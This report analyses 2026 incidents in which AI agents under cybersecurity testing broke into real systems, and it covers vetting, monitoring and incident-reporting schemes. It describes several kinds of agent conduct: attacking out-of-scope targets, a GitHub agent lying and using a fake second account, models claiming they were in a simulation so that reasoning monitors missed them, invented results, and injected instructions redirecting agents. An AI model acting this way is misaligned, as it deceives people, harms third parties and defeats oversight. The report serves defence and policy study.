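An attacker who takes over a vetted account gets the access its owner was granted. OpenAI's assessment of the risks from Astra includes compromised accounts. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must first list the network addresses they will send requests from. This makes a stolen password less useful from any other address, but it gives little protection if the intruder is already inside the organisation's network.

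Insiders are harder to stop because they are who they say they are. An employee of a respectable testing firm could use the firm's access against a former employer. Background checks may exclude some people with a record of misconduct, but they can't predict a first offence. Providers have to rely mostly on monitoring and on the employee's fear of getting caught. The firm is probably better placed than the provider to notice that no client ordered the work.

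Someone could also share or resell their access. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak Blue covers only a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or project, with a particular model and product. Reselling therefore breaks the rules, but OpenAI may see only an approved account making plausible requests.

When a security company builds a product on OpenAI's models, the people using the product are the company's customers. The company can attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests. If one customer's activity looks suspicious, OpenAI can then suspend that customer alone, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole company. This gives the company a strong reason to use identifiers, though OpenAI still depends on it to assign them honestly.

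Even with identifiers, the provider may not know what the client agreed to. A penetration tester's requests look the same whether the client authorised a test of one website or of its entire network, and the provider doesn't normally see the contract that specifies which.

For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI applies extra checks to each request as it arrives and may cut off an answer partway through. These customers may have more requests wrongly blocked, because OpenAI has less context for judging them.

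Other defenders have commercial reasons for not wanting to share their work. In late October, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and its safeguards against misuse, even if users had opted out of sharing, Johnson reports. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Defenders' real work is probably some of the best material for training a classifier to recognise them, but it is also valuable to their competitors.

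Vetting can also exclude people who deserve access. A retired engineer or a student may be excellent at finding flaws but have no employer to vouch for them. They can pass OpenAI's identity check, but a passport isn't evidence of skill or permission. A record of flaws they have responsibly reported might be better evidence, though it would still favour people who are already established. It also wouldn't make anyone else responsible if things went wrong, as an institution's backing does.

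Mistaking a defender for an attacker is especially harmful during an emergency. When OpenAI suspends access over suspicious activity, users who can't wait out the seven-day period have to contact support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were active against it for less than five days. Unless support acted quickly, a company that lost its AI tools at the start of a similar attack could still be without them when the attack ended.

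### Keeping an agent within its scope

An honest, vetted user can make a legitimate request and still cause a break-in. Every authorised test has a scope, which defines the systems the tester may touch and what they may do there. An AI agent that gets stuck on its assigned target may try an unauthorised one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the ExploitGym test, which OpenAI was entitled to run.

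OpenAI makes customers responsible for much of the prevention. Under its trusted access scheme, it decides who may use a model but doesn't set up their tools or define the scope of their work. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to check each sensitive action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out. The software should refuse unauthorised actions, pause for a person's approval when an action is ambiguous or risky, and stop if the check is unavailable. Developers should separately restrict the agent's access to files and networks, so that a mistake by the model doesn't immediately lead to an intrusion.

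This is good advice, but it takes skill to follow. OpenAI, which has far more engineers than a small testing firm, failed to contain its own agents in July.

AI companies can also train models to respect limits. OpenAI tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planting an easier target in the system that ran the test. The models were supposed to leave the planted target alone, even if they kept failing at the assigned problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

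| What the model did in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

This is a large improvement. OpenAI did not train Astra on planted targets like these, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. The 19% in the second row mostly involved low-stakes situations. OpenAI cautions that the planted-target test covered only two services in unusually difficult challenges, so the zero doesn't prove Astra would respect every limit in real work. In simulations of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, although it received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for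 more serious misbehaviour.

GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, said the company wanted the model to follow instructions about "what you should touch and what you should not touch". The training should help in similar situations. But because the model trained on that simulation, a good result on it would be weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than Astra's result on a test Astra hadn't trained for.

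Hostile material can also lead an agent out of scope. An agent investigating a break-in has to read files the attacker left behind, which may contain instructions meant to redirect it. The testing company Gray Swan estimated that, given 15 attempts per scenario, such instructions would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Even at Astra's lower rate, an investigator who gives an agent thousands of an attacker's files would want to limit what the agent can do.

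OpenAI has added a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions as it works and can intervene if the model seriously misbehaves. It covers all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so it could catch an agent a careless customer left unsupervised. However, OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. So customers still need limits that don't depend on what the model writes, such as a network connection that reaches only the systems under test. A firm that can't build these limits itself would be safer buying a testing product that already has them.

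## How hosts, projects and AI companies detect AI-driven intrusions

Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents about two days after they broke into its systems. At least two other organisations that AI agents broke into during tests in 2026 did not notice until an AI company told them.

### A malicious change on GitHub

In late July 2026, AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in one long effort by a single agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

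The Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that myNetwork, a small open-source program on GitHub, was connected to its task. It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve his CV when he spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account, posing as a German engineer, to support its claim. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person.

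Demir settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Claude about it, which helped to expose an agent that also ran on an Anthropic model. The project's maintainer then refused the change. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent briefly had access to Demir's test environment. Someone who ran the code on an ordinary laptop might have given the agent access to that machine.

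GitHub had noticed part of this on its own. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that GitHub suspended an agent's account for creating several malicious repositories, and that the agent appealed. Nothing public suggests that GitHub knew an AI agent was running the account, or that it had linked the agents' various accounts to a British government test.

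AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the change it had proposed on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

That was a quick response to activity that had begun up to three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the tests themselves. AISI was also a little lucky that the agents used Tor. Cimpanu (2026), in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, points out that this traffic looked odd because the agents already had permission to use the internet. An agent that did the same things over its normal connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

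Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and at one point that model refused to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving deception and account compromise. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers in UK government hacking* describes the refusal, which AISI came across in its investigation. Monitoring for such refusals during the run could have alerted somebody.

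AISI told GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. AISI also contacted Anthropic, the maintainer and Demir, who until then thought he had caught a human hacker. OpenAI heard on 3 August. AISI has since reviewed all 122 runs, which contain more than 212,000 messages, and begun scanning about 40,000 older runs for similar behaviour. Schneier notes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that AISI published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done.

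Open-source projects have an advantage in detecting intrusions because anyone can read a proposed change before it goes in. But this project was saved by Demir, a student who happened to be looking for something to put on his CV, and many small projects have only one maintainer and no one like him to help. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

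OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents. It informed the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It found a fourth incident in August.

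All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that checks models for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open.

| Model | What it did | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | 24 July |
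| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | 24 July |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | 24 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January | August |

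The three organisations in the July report did not come forward. Anthropic managed to reach two of them before it published, and neither had detected anything. It has since notified everyone affected by the four incidents, but has not said whether the victims of the January incident had noticed it.

PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed, did react quickly. Its automatic checks removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour. They could detect that the package was malicious without establishing that an AI had written it, or why. But removing it didn't help the 15 systems that had already run it, and PyPI learned of the test only when Anthropic got in touch.

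Anthropic was much slower to discover its own incidents. The earliest of the three July incidents dated from April, and about seven months passed before it found the one from January. Its first search used an AI agent to pick out the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a batch. Anthropic found the missing runs while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate.

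Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but the method has already missed one incident and could miss another.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why such cases are hard to find. Ordinary security monitoring looks for attacks, but attacking is the task in these tests, so nearly every log looks alarming. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs went wrong, usually late, after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's July figures fit this, with six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500.

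This is a good explanation of why nobody spotted the attacks by reading transcripts, but a weaker excuse for missing them altogether. A test that is supposed to be sealed off should produce no outside traffic, and people can check for that without understanding what the model is doing. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring seemed like a problem to solve before selling the tests (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

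Anthropic has run its newer monitors on the old transcripts. Those that can block a model as it works reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that also compared the reasoning with the network traffic would be harder to mislead.

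Anthropic also reports that the classifiers on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked the three July incidents, but it had left them off in the tests. So, like OpenAI, it was monitoring its customers more closely than its own experiments, even though the experiments used less restricted models.

### What Meta and Irregular have disclosed

Other developers used the same Irregular test. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during the test. According to OODA Loop, Irregular also told Meta that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had got out of the test. People familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had breached a company and changed that company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

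Meta confirmed the incident in early August and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). It did not say at the time whether the company had noticed the intrusion. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask when it had detected the activity and when it had told the organisation concerned. Anthropic and AISI had answered those questions in their first reports.

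Irregular has confirmed that models from several of its customers attacked the same real website, because it had the same name as the fictional company in the test. It has not given a total. A spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular's later account used words like "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that an outside reader could not test anything in it.

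Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were told. If it has found them all, the missing total does little harm to the victims. But its audit was still under way when it wrote this, so a company that has heard nothing cannot tell whether it was unaffected or has not yet been identified in the logs.

### Watching customers for deliberate misuse

AI companies also look for customers who deliberately use their models to break into computer systems. The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude. Over about ten days, it determined the extent of the activity, closed the accounts involved, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In November 2025, it published a report attributing the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

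The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence*, an analysis from a British research institute, lists collecting credentials and copying data among the tasks that AI handled. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running authorised tests.

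Anthropic was well placed to see this because it had the full list of targets. A provider that finds one suspicious session can look for others from the same customer and may be able to warn a target before the attacker gets in.

Many security researchers were unhappy with the report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, was among those who pointed out the omission. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the attack, since the group had mostly used common open-source tools.

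Anthropic may have had reasons to withhold some details. Indicators can identify a victim, and attackers who see them published will change their equipment. But the critics' complaint was fair on this point, because security companies routinely publish indicators anyway, and an organisation that Anthropic had not identified as a target had no other way to check whether it had been attacked.

The missing indicators are a separate problem from the estimate that AI did most of the work. A list of addresses would have helped defenders, but only the transcripts could show how much a person had steered the model, and Anthropic did not publish them. Anthropic did admit in the report that Claude had exaggerated its results to its operators and sometimes invented them, which an advertisement would usually leave out. Still, the 80% to 90% estimate is Anthropic's own. Anthropic has agreed to give METR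 wide access to transcripts and staff for the 2026 test incidents, and a similar arrangement would make future misuse reports more convincing.

By April 2026, Anthropic was presenting openness as a policy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, promised transparency at a SANS Institute event and said he hoped other labs would offer "the same level of visibility".

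Outside observers have also found misuse in 2026, such as the zero-day attack that Google confirmed in May, but they usually have less evidence than a provider has. Cisco Talos relied on logs that careless attackers left behind. In August, the software security company Sonatype was tracking almost 850 malicious packages uploaded to npm, a public store of JavaScript code. According to Cimpanu's summary, automation was heavily involved. That could mean an AI agent or an ordinary script, and the packages alone may not be enough to tell which.

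### Why a host can seldom say who did it

GitHub or PyPI can usually recognise harmful code, but finding out what produced it is much harder and involves several questions.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent was at work at all. Demir argued with one at length and took it for a person, partly because it lied to him. Speed and odd working hours are only weak clues, because people have used scripts to open accounts and upload files in bulk for years, and many developers now legitimately have AI agents propose changes for them at all hours. A host that treated agent-like behaviour as suspicious would mostly annoy honest users. It would also miss an agent that waits a few minutes before replying, as the one on GitHub did to make its second account look independent.

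A host may also be unable to tell whose model was involved, because it sees an account, an email address and a network address, none of which necessarily identifies the model. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a GitHub credential that an agent running another company's model had left in public. Two companies' models could therefore have acted through the same account. If GitHub had correctly traced the account to an Anthropic model, it would still have been wrong about some of the activity. With an open-weight model, there may be no provider to ask.

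Intent is the hardest to establish, because even people with all the transcripts disagree or change their minds. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had kept saying it thought everything was simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew much of that assessment. It now thinks Mythos 5 explained away good evidence that the model was on the real internet, and says the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote. AISI is also unsure how far its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

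A host has none of this material. The espionage group said it was running an authorised test, and AISI really was running one, but the target of either would have seen an intruder trying to get in. The distinction hardly matters for the first few hours, since the host should remove the code and close the accounts either way. It matters afterwards because a spy will probably come back by another route, while a developer whose test has gone wrong can switch the agents off if someone tells it about the intrusion.

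### Records that would help

The quickest way to identify an agent is to match the victim's records with the provider's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July, partly by chance. To do this deliberately, a victim or host would need to share a few facts, such as the times of the activity, the accounts and addresses used, and fingerprints of any files left behind. AI companies and testers could then search their logs for matches.

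Hosts would also need to know whom to ask. A small project like myNetwork can't write to every AI company each time it rejects a strange change. GitHub could more easily collect such reports and pass on the serious ones. Testers could help by recording which network addresses their tests use, and when, and by having someone on duty to confirm whether suspicious activity is theirs. If AISI had done this, GitHub might have connected the account it suspended with the tests while they were still running. The list wouldn't identify an agent that hides its address, as AISI's agent sometimes did, but an agent that hasn't detected that it is outside a test may not hide its address.

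Full transcripts would settle more questions, but they can contain stolen passwords and the names of victims. Anthropic released a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which seems sensible because confidentiality agreements are hard to negotiate during an emergency.

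None of these methods works if the organisation running the agent kept no records. Cimpanu wonders whether a bank that rents Mythos or Sol for security testing would notice the model leaving its network, given that the AI companies and AISI took days, or in Anthropic's case months, to notice. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check now whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, approvals and outside contacts. It doubts that all companies have monitoring and notification procedures like AISI's.

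Public records of incidents also need care. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that a British government lab developed the AI that Demir caught, but Anthropic developed it and the lab was testing it. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who relied on the entry to count incidents involving Anthropic's models would miss the most serious one that AISI found. Separate fields for the model's developer, the organisation running it and the owner of the account would prevent this mistake. Each field should allow "unknown", because that will often be the only accurate answer in the first days.

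## Voluntary rules for sharing AI incidents

A victim and an AI company can match their records only if both share them, and in 2026 most of this sharing was voluntary. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers and from the AI companies, victims and government testers involved. Many security specialists want more sharing but disagree about how much should be public.

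### Publish quickly or report in confidence

The main argument for publishing quickly is that a company can't privately warn people it doesn't know are at risk. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July helped OpenAI trace the break-in to its own agents, and OpenAI's announcement five days later prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. A confidential report would have helped Anthropic only if somebody had passed it on. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, quickly spotted what OpenAI's first account left out.

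The case for confidential reporting is that companies tend to publish only the incidents they can't hide. OpenAI did not fully disclose its warnings of May and June until late August, long after the break-in had made headlines. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes them when an agent probes a boundary and fails. Krell also thinks vulnerability disclosure suits such cases poorly, since there may be no patch to issue. OpenAI, for example, had no obvious place to report that its agents were leaving one another notes.

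The two sides are partly talking about different information. A possible victim needs to learn quickly how to recognise the intruder, but doesn't need to know that an engineer saw an alert and let the test continue. Other AI developers could learn a lot from the engineer's decision, though it is also what a company least wants to publish.

### The aviation model

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since the 1970s. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using it in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction, and Accascina flew into the corner of restricted airspace, believing the controller had given permission. The mistake had no consequences, but the same misunderstanding could be dangerous another time.

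The pilot sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes identifying details, returns proof of filing, and adds the report to a database that any pilot can read. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize pilots, waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the pilot reported promptly. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter from the AI agent company TinyFish, credits these protections for the system's more than one million reports and says that no reporter's identity has ever leaked.

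The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. American aviation therefore combines confidential reports of near misses with public investigations of crashes.

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a similar system for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software around an AI agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, while NASA's system relies on pilots' voluntary reports. SAFE would use one channel for both the notes OpenAI found in May, which by aviation's standards would suit a confidential report, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which would call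 for a public investigation.

SAFE also lacks most of the protections that persuade pilots to report:

| Protection | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the reports | A public agency with no power to punish | An exchange with independent governance, still to be set up |
| The reporter's identity | NASA removes it before others see the report | Reports are confidential, and published findings leave out names |
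| Penalties | The FAA waives most of them for accidental violations | No waiver |
| Claims by victims | The waiver covers only FAA penalties | Victims and regulators "retain their legal rights" |

The alliance can't fix all of this by editing its draft, because only lawmakers or regulators can waive a penalty. Anonymity would also be harder to provide than it is for pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detail such as the name of a test could reveal which one wrote a report.

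Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes from test environments. He pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane whether or not its pilot reports anything, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That seems a fair defence of a first step, but SAFE would still have no independent way to notice a missing report.

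### What SAFE would require

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on a draft led by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. The draft is for AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

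Members would report an incident if an AI system got into somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and members would have to report an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The rules would clearly cover the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI while writing that nothing around it was real.

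After an incident, members would have to keep nine kinds of evidence, including the instructions the agent received, a trace of its actions, the tools it used, its permissions and credentials, and any human approvals. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* warns that such a list also determines which incidents the institution recognizes. A bank that never logged its agent's actions might have nothing to submit. The evidence is also dangerous to store because it can contain working passwords. A sensible exchange would collect descriptions of most of it and leave the originals with the member.

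SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and turn them into guidance, tests and detection rules that anyone could reuse. In the tests Irregular built, models from several developers attacked the same real website. If somebody had noticed the first case, a shared warning might have led the other developers to check their network settings.

The front page of the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so the rules do not yet bind anyone.

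In October, the US government published voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as a case in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance advises developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

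The two definitions overlap but would sort some cases differently. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had told Claude what to do, so its break-ins would not be control incidents, although they seem to fit SAFE's wording. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the reverse case. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident. It is less clear that using a public form counts as unauthorised access under SAFE.

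### The clock applied to July

SAFE's deadlines came too late for the Hugging Face intrusion. To help assess what they would have changed, the table counts from 5 July, when OpenAI opened an incident after its agents had taken over a software store on its research network.

| Step in the SAFE draft | Time allowed | Due date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | At once | Told JFrog about the flaw in its product on 6 July |
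| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 8 July | Knew of no exposed customers |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 9 July | Had no such body to report to |
| Publish preliminary facts | 30 days | 4 August | Described the incident at a conference on 5 August |
| Report on remediation | 90 days | 3 October | Published its technical report on 26 August |

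The confidential report would have been due on Thursday 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Even so, SAFE probably would not have prevented the break-in.

The incident might not have been reportable. As far as the responders knew, it involved no outside company, so it would have had to qualify as one of the near misses that members must report.

The report could also have contained only what the leaders of the response understood. They did not know about the agents' message board, so they would probably have described a software flaw that JFrog was already fixing. They had no reason to mention Hugging Face, so SAFE would have had nobody specific to warn. Even an alert analyst who read the report on Friday could have sent only a general notice that agents under test at some company had been getting out. Such a vague notice might have made Hugging Face take its weekend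 alerts more seriously, but this seems unlikely.

OpenAI had also restarted its tests on 7 July, two days before the report would have been due. Under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, developers should verify and strengthen containment before they resume, which would have applied before the reporting deadline. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, so this rule would have helped only if the check had been thorough enough to find the agents' other routes to the internet.

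The reporting deadline looks more useful if it also applies to the earlier warnings. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 2 July, and one on the agents that staff caught in late May would have been due in early June. Someone writing a third report in six weeks might well have reread the first two and noticed the message board in both. This benefit would come from making one person at OpenAI responsible for all such reports, which a company can do without joining a sharing scheme.

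The draft's deadlines would hardly have mattered for the break-in itself. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the company's credentials and disclosed the break-in publicly the next day, about four weeks before the draft would have required it to.

Reporting deadlines do not help until someone detects the incident. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which had passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

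### Reasons to stay silent

Lawsuits are probably the strongest deterrent to sharing incident reports. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want this information. TinyFish makes the same point about the logs that SAFE would require members to keep. Reporting an incident should not take away victims' right to sue the company that harmed them, but a narrower protection could keep the confidential report out of court while leaving the original logs available as evidence. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. A trial makes sense because an overly generous safe harbour would also protect careless companies.

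Openness can also damage a company's reputation. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. This seems to have happened in the summer, when AISI and Anthropic gave critics far more detail to examine than Meta did.

Contracts can also prevent companies from sharing incidents. A testing company may have promised its clients secrecy, and an intrusion log may contain a third party's data. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect members' existing legal and contractual obligations. That is hard to avoid, but a company could sometimes justify withholding information by citing a confidentiality agreement it wrote itself. Members could reduce the problem by adding an exception for safety reports to their standard contracts before an incident occurs.

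Investigations can also justify a delay, since police may ask a victim to say nothing while they trace an intruder. The draft therefore makes the 30-day public report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each of these exceptions is reasonable, but together they could allow a reluctant company to put off publication indefinitely. Accascina suggests a default of confidential reports and public lessons, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but somebody else would help decide whether publication was safe.

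The alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing to overcome these fears. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which developed the models behind the summer's known test incidents, had not joined the alliance by October.

Without them, SAFE would mostly receive victims' logs, not the transcripts that show what the agents were trying to do. The alliance also campaigns for open models, which may put off companies like Anthropic that sell access to closed ones. SAFE might attract more AI companies if it became a separate organisation with no position on open models. Accascina would go further and give public bodies such as the OECD a role in defining incidents and sharing the lessons, without letting them read the confidential reports.

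### FLARE-AI and older networks

SAFE is for organisations that operate AI systems or are harmed by those systems' mistakes. FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is mainly for outsiders who find a problem in a system. It grew out of a proposal in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which also called for AI companies to promise not to penalise researchers who test their models in good faith. Some companies' terms of use forbid the reverse engineering that such research can involve.

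In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know where to send a report, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that many jailbreaks end up on social media as a result.

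The researchers propose a common form. The person reporting first states what kind of problem they have found and then sees only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. The form produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format, which the person can download without leaving a copy behind or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. A common form matters most for a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, because whoever finds one currently has to fill in a different form for each company.

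The short form is a compromise between people who report flaws, who want few questions, and developers, who need to know which version of a model was involved and whether the person used it through a website, an app or another company's product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design, so FLARE-AI has cooperation from companies that SAFE still lacks. FLARE-AI is also less demanding, since receiving a complaint about a model is easier than admitting that the model broke into another company.

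FLARE-AI would have been little help to Sinan Can Demir, the student who caught an agent on GitHub in July. Demir thought the agent was a person, so would have had no reason to open a form about AI. A host such as GitHub would have had to recognise the case as an AI incident and pass it on.

Banks, hospitals and other industries have for years run information sharing and analysis centres to share warnings about attackers. Members exchange indicators of compromise, often within hours. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a large national exercise, found that participants valued the speed and familiarity of such networks but thought they could be more useful, and that coordination depends on established relationships. The July case partly supports this last finding, because OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face as an existing customer.

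These networks work best against deliberate attackers who reuse the same equipment. Their members could have immediately used the indicators that Anthropic left out of its 2025 espionage report. They have less use for the address of an agent that escaped from a test, since its developer will probably have shut it down by the time the warning arrives. Other developers need to know how the agent got out and why nobody stopped it. A hospital would therefore gain more from its industry's existing network than from SAFE, as long as AI companies send their warnings there too.

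## Legal duties to report an AI-driven intrusion

SAFE would bind only the organisations that join it, but several laws already require serious intrusions to be reported. The AI developer may have to report what its model did, the victim may have to report the harm to its systems and data, and the maker of the exploited software may have to report the flaw. Legislators wrote most of these laws with human attackers in mind.

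| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom, and by when | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", usually one that kills or injures someone | State Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Anonymised yearly figures |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | A new state AI office, 72 hours | Public records law does not cover the reports |
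| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | European AI Office, 2 to 15 days | No general duty to publish |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Most medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services | A significant incident | National cyber authority or response team: warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | Only what the authority decides to release |
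| EU's data protection law, GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority, 72 hours | The people affected must hear if the risk to them is high |
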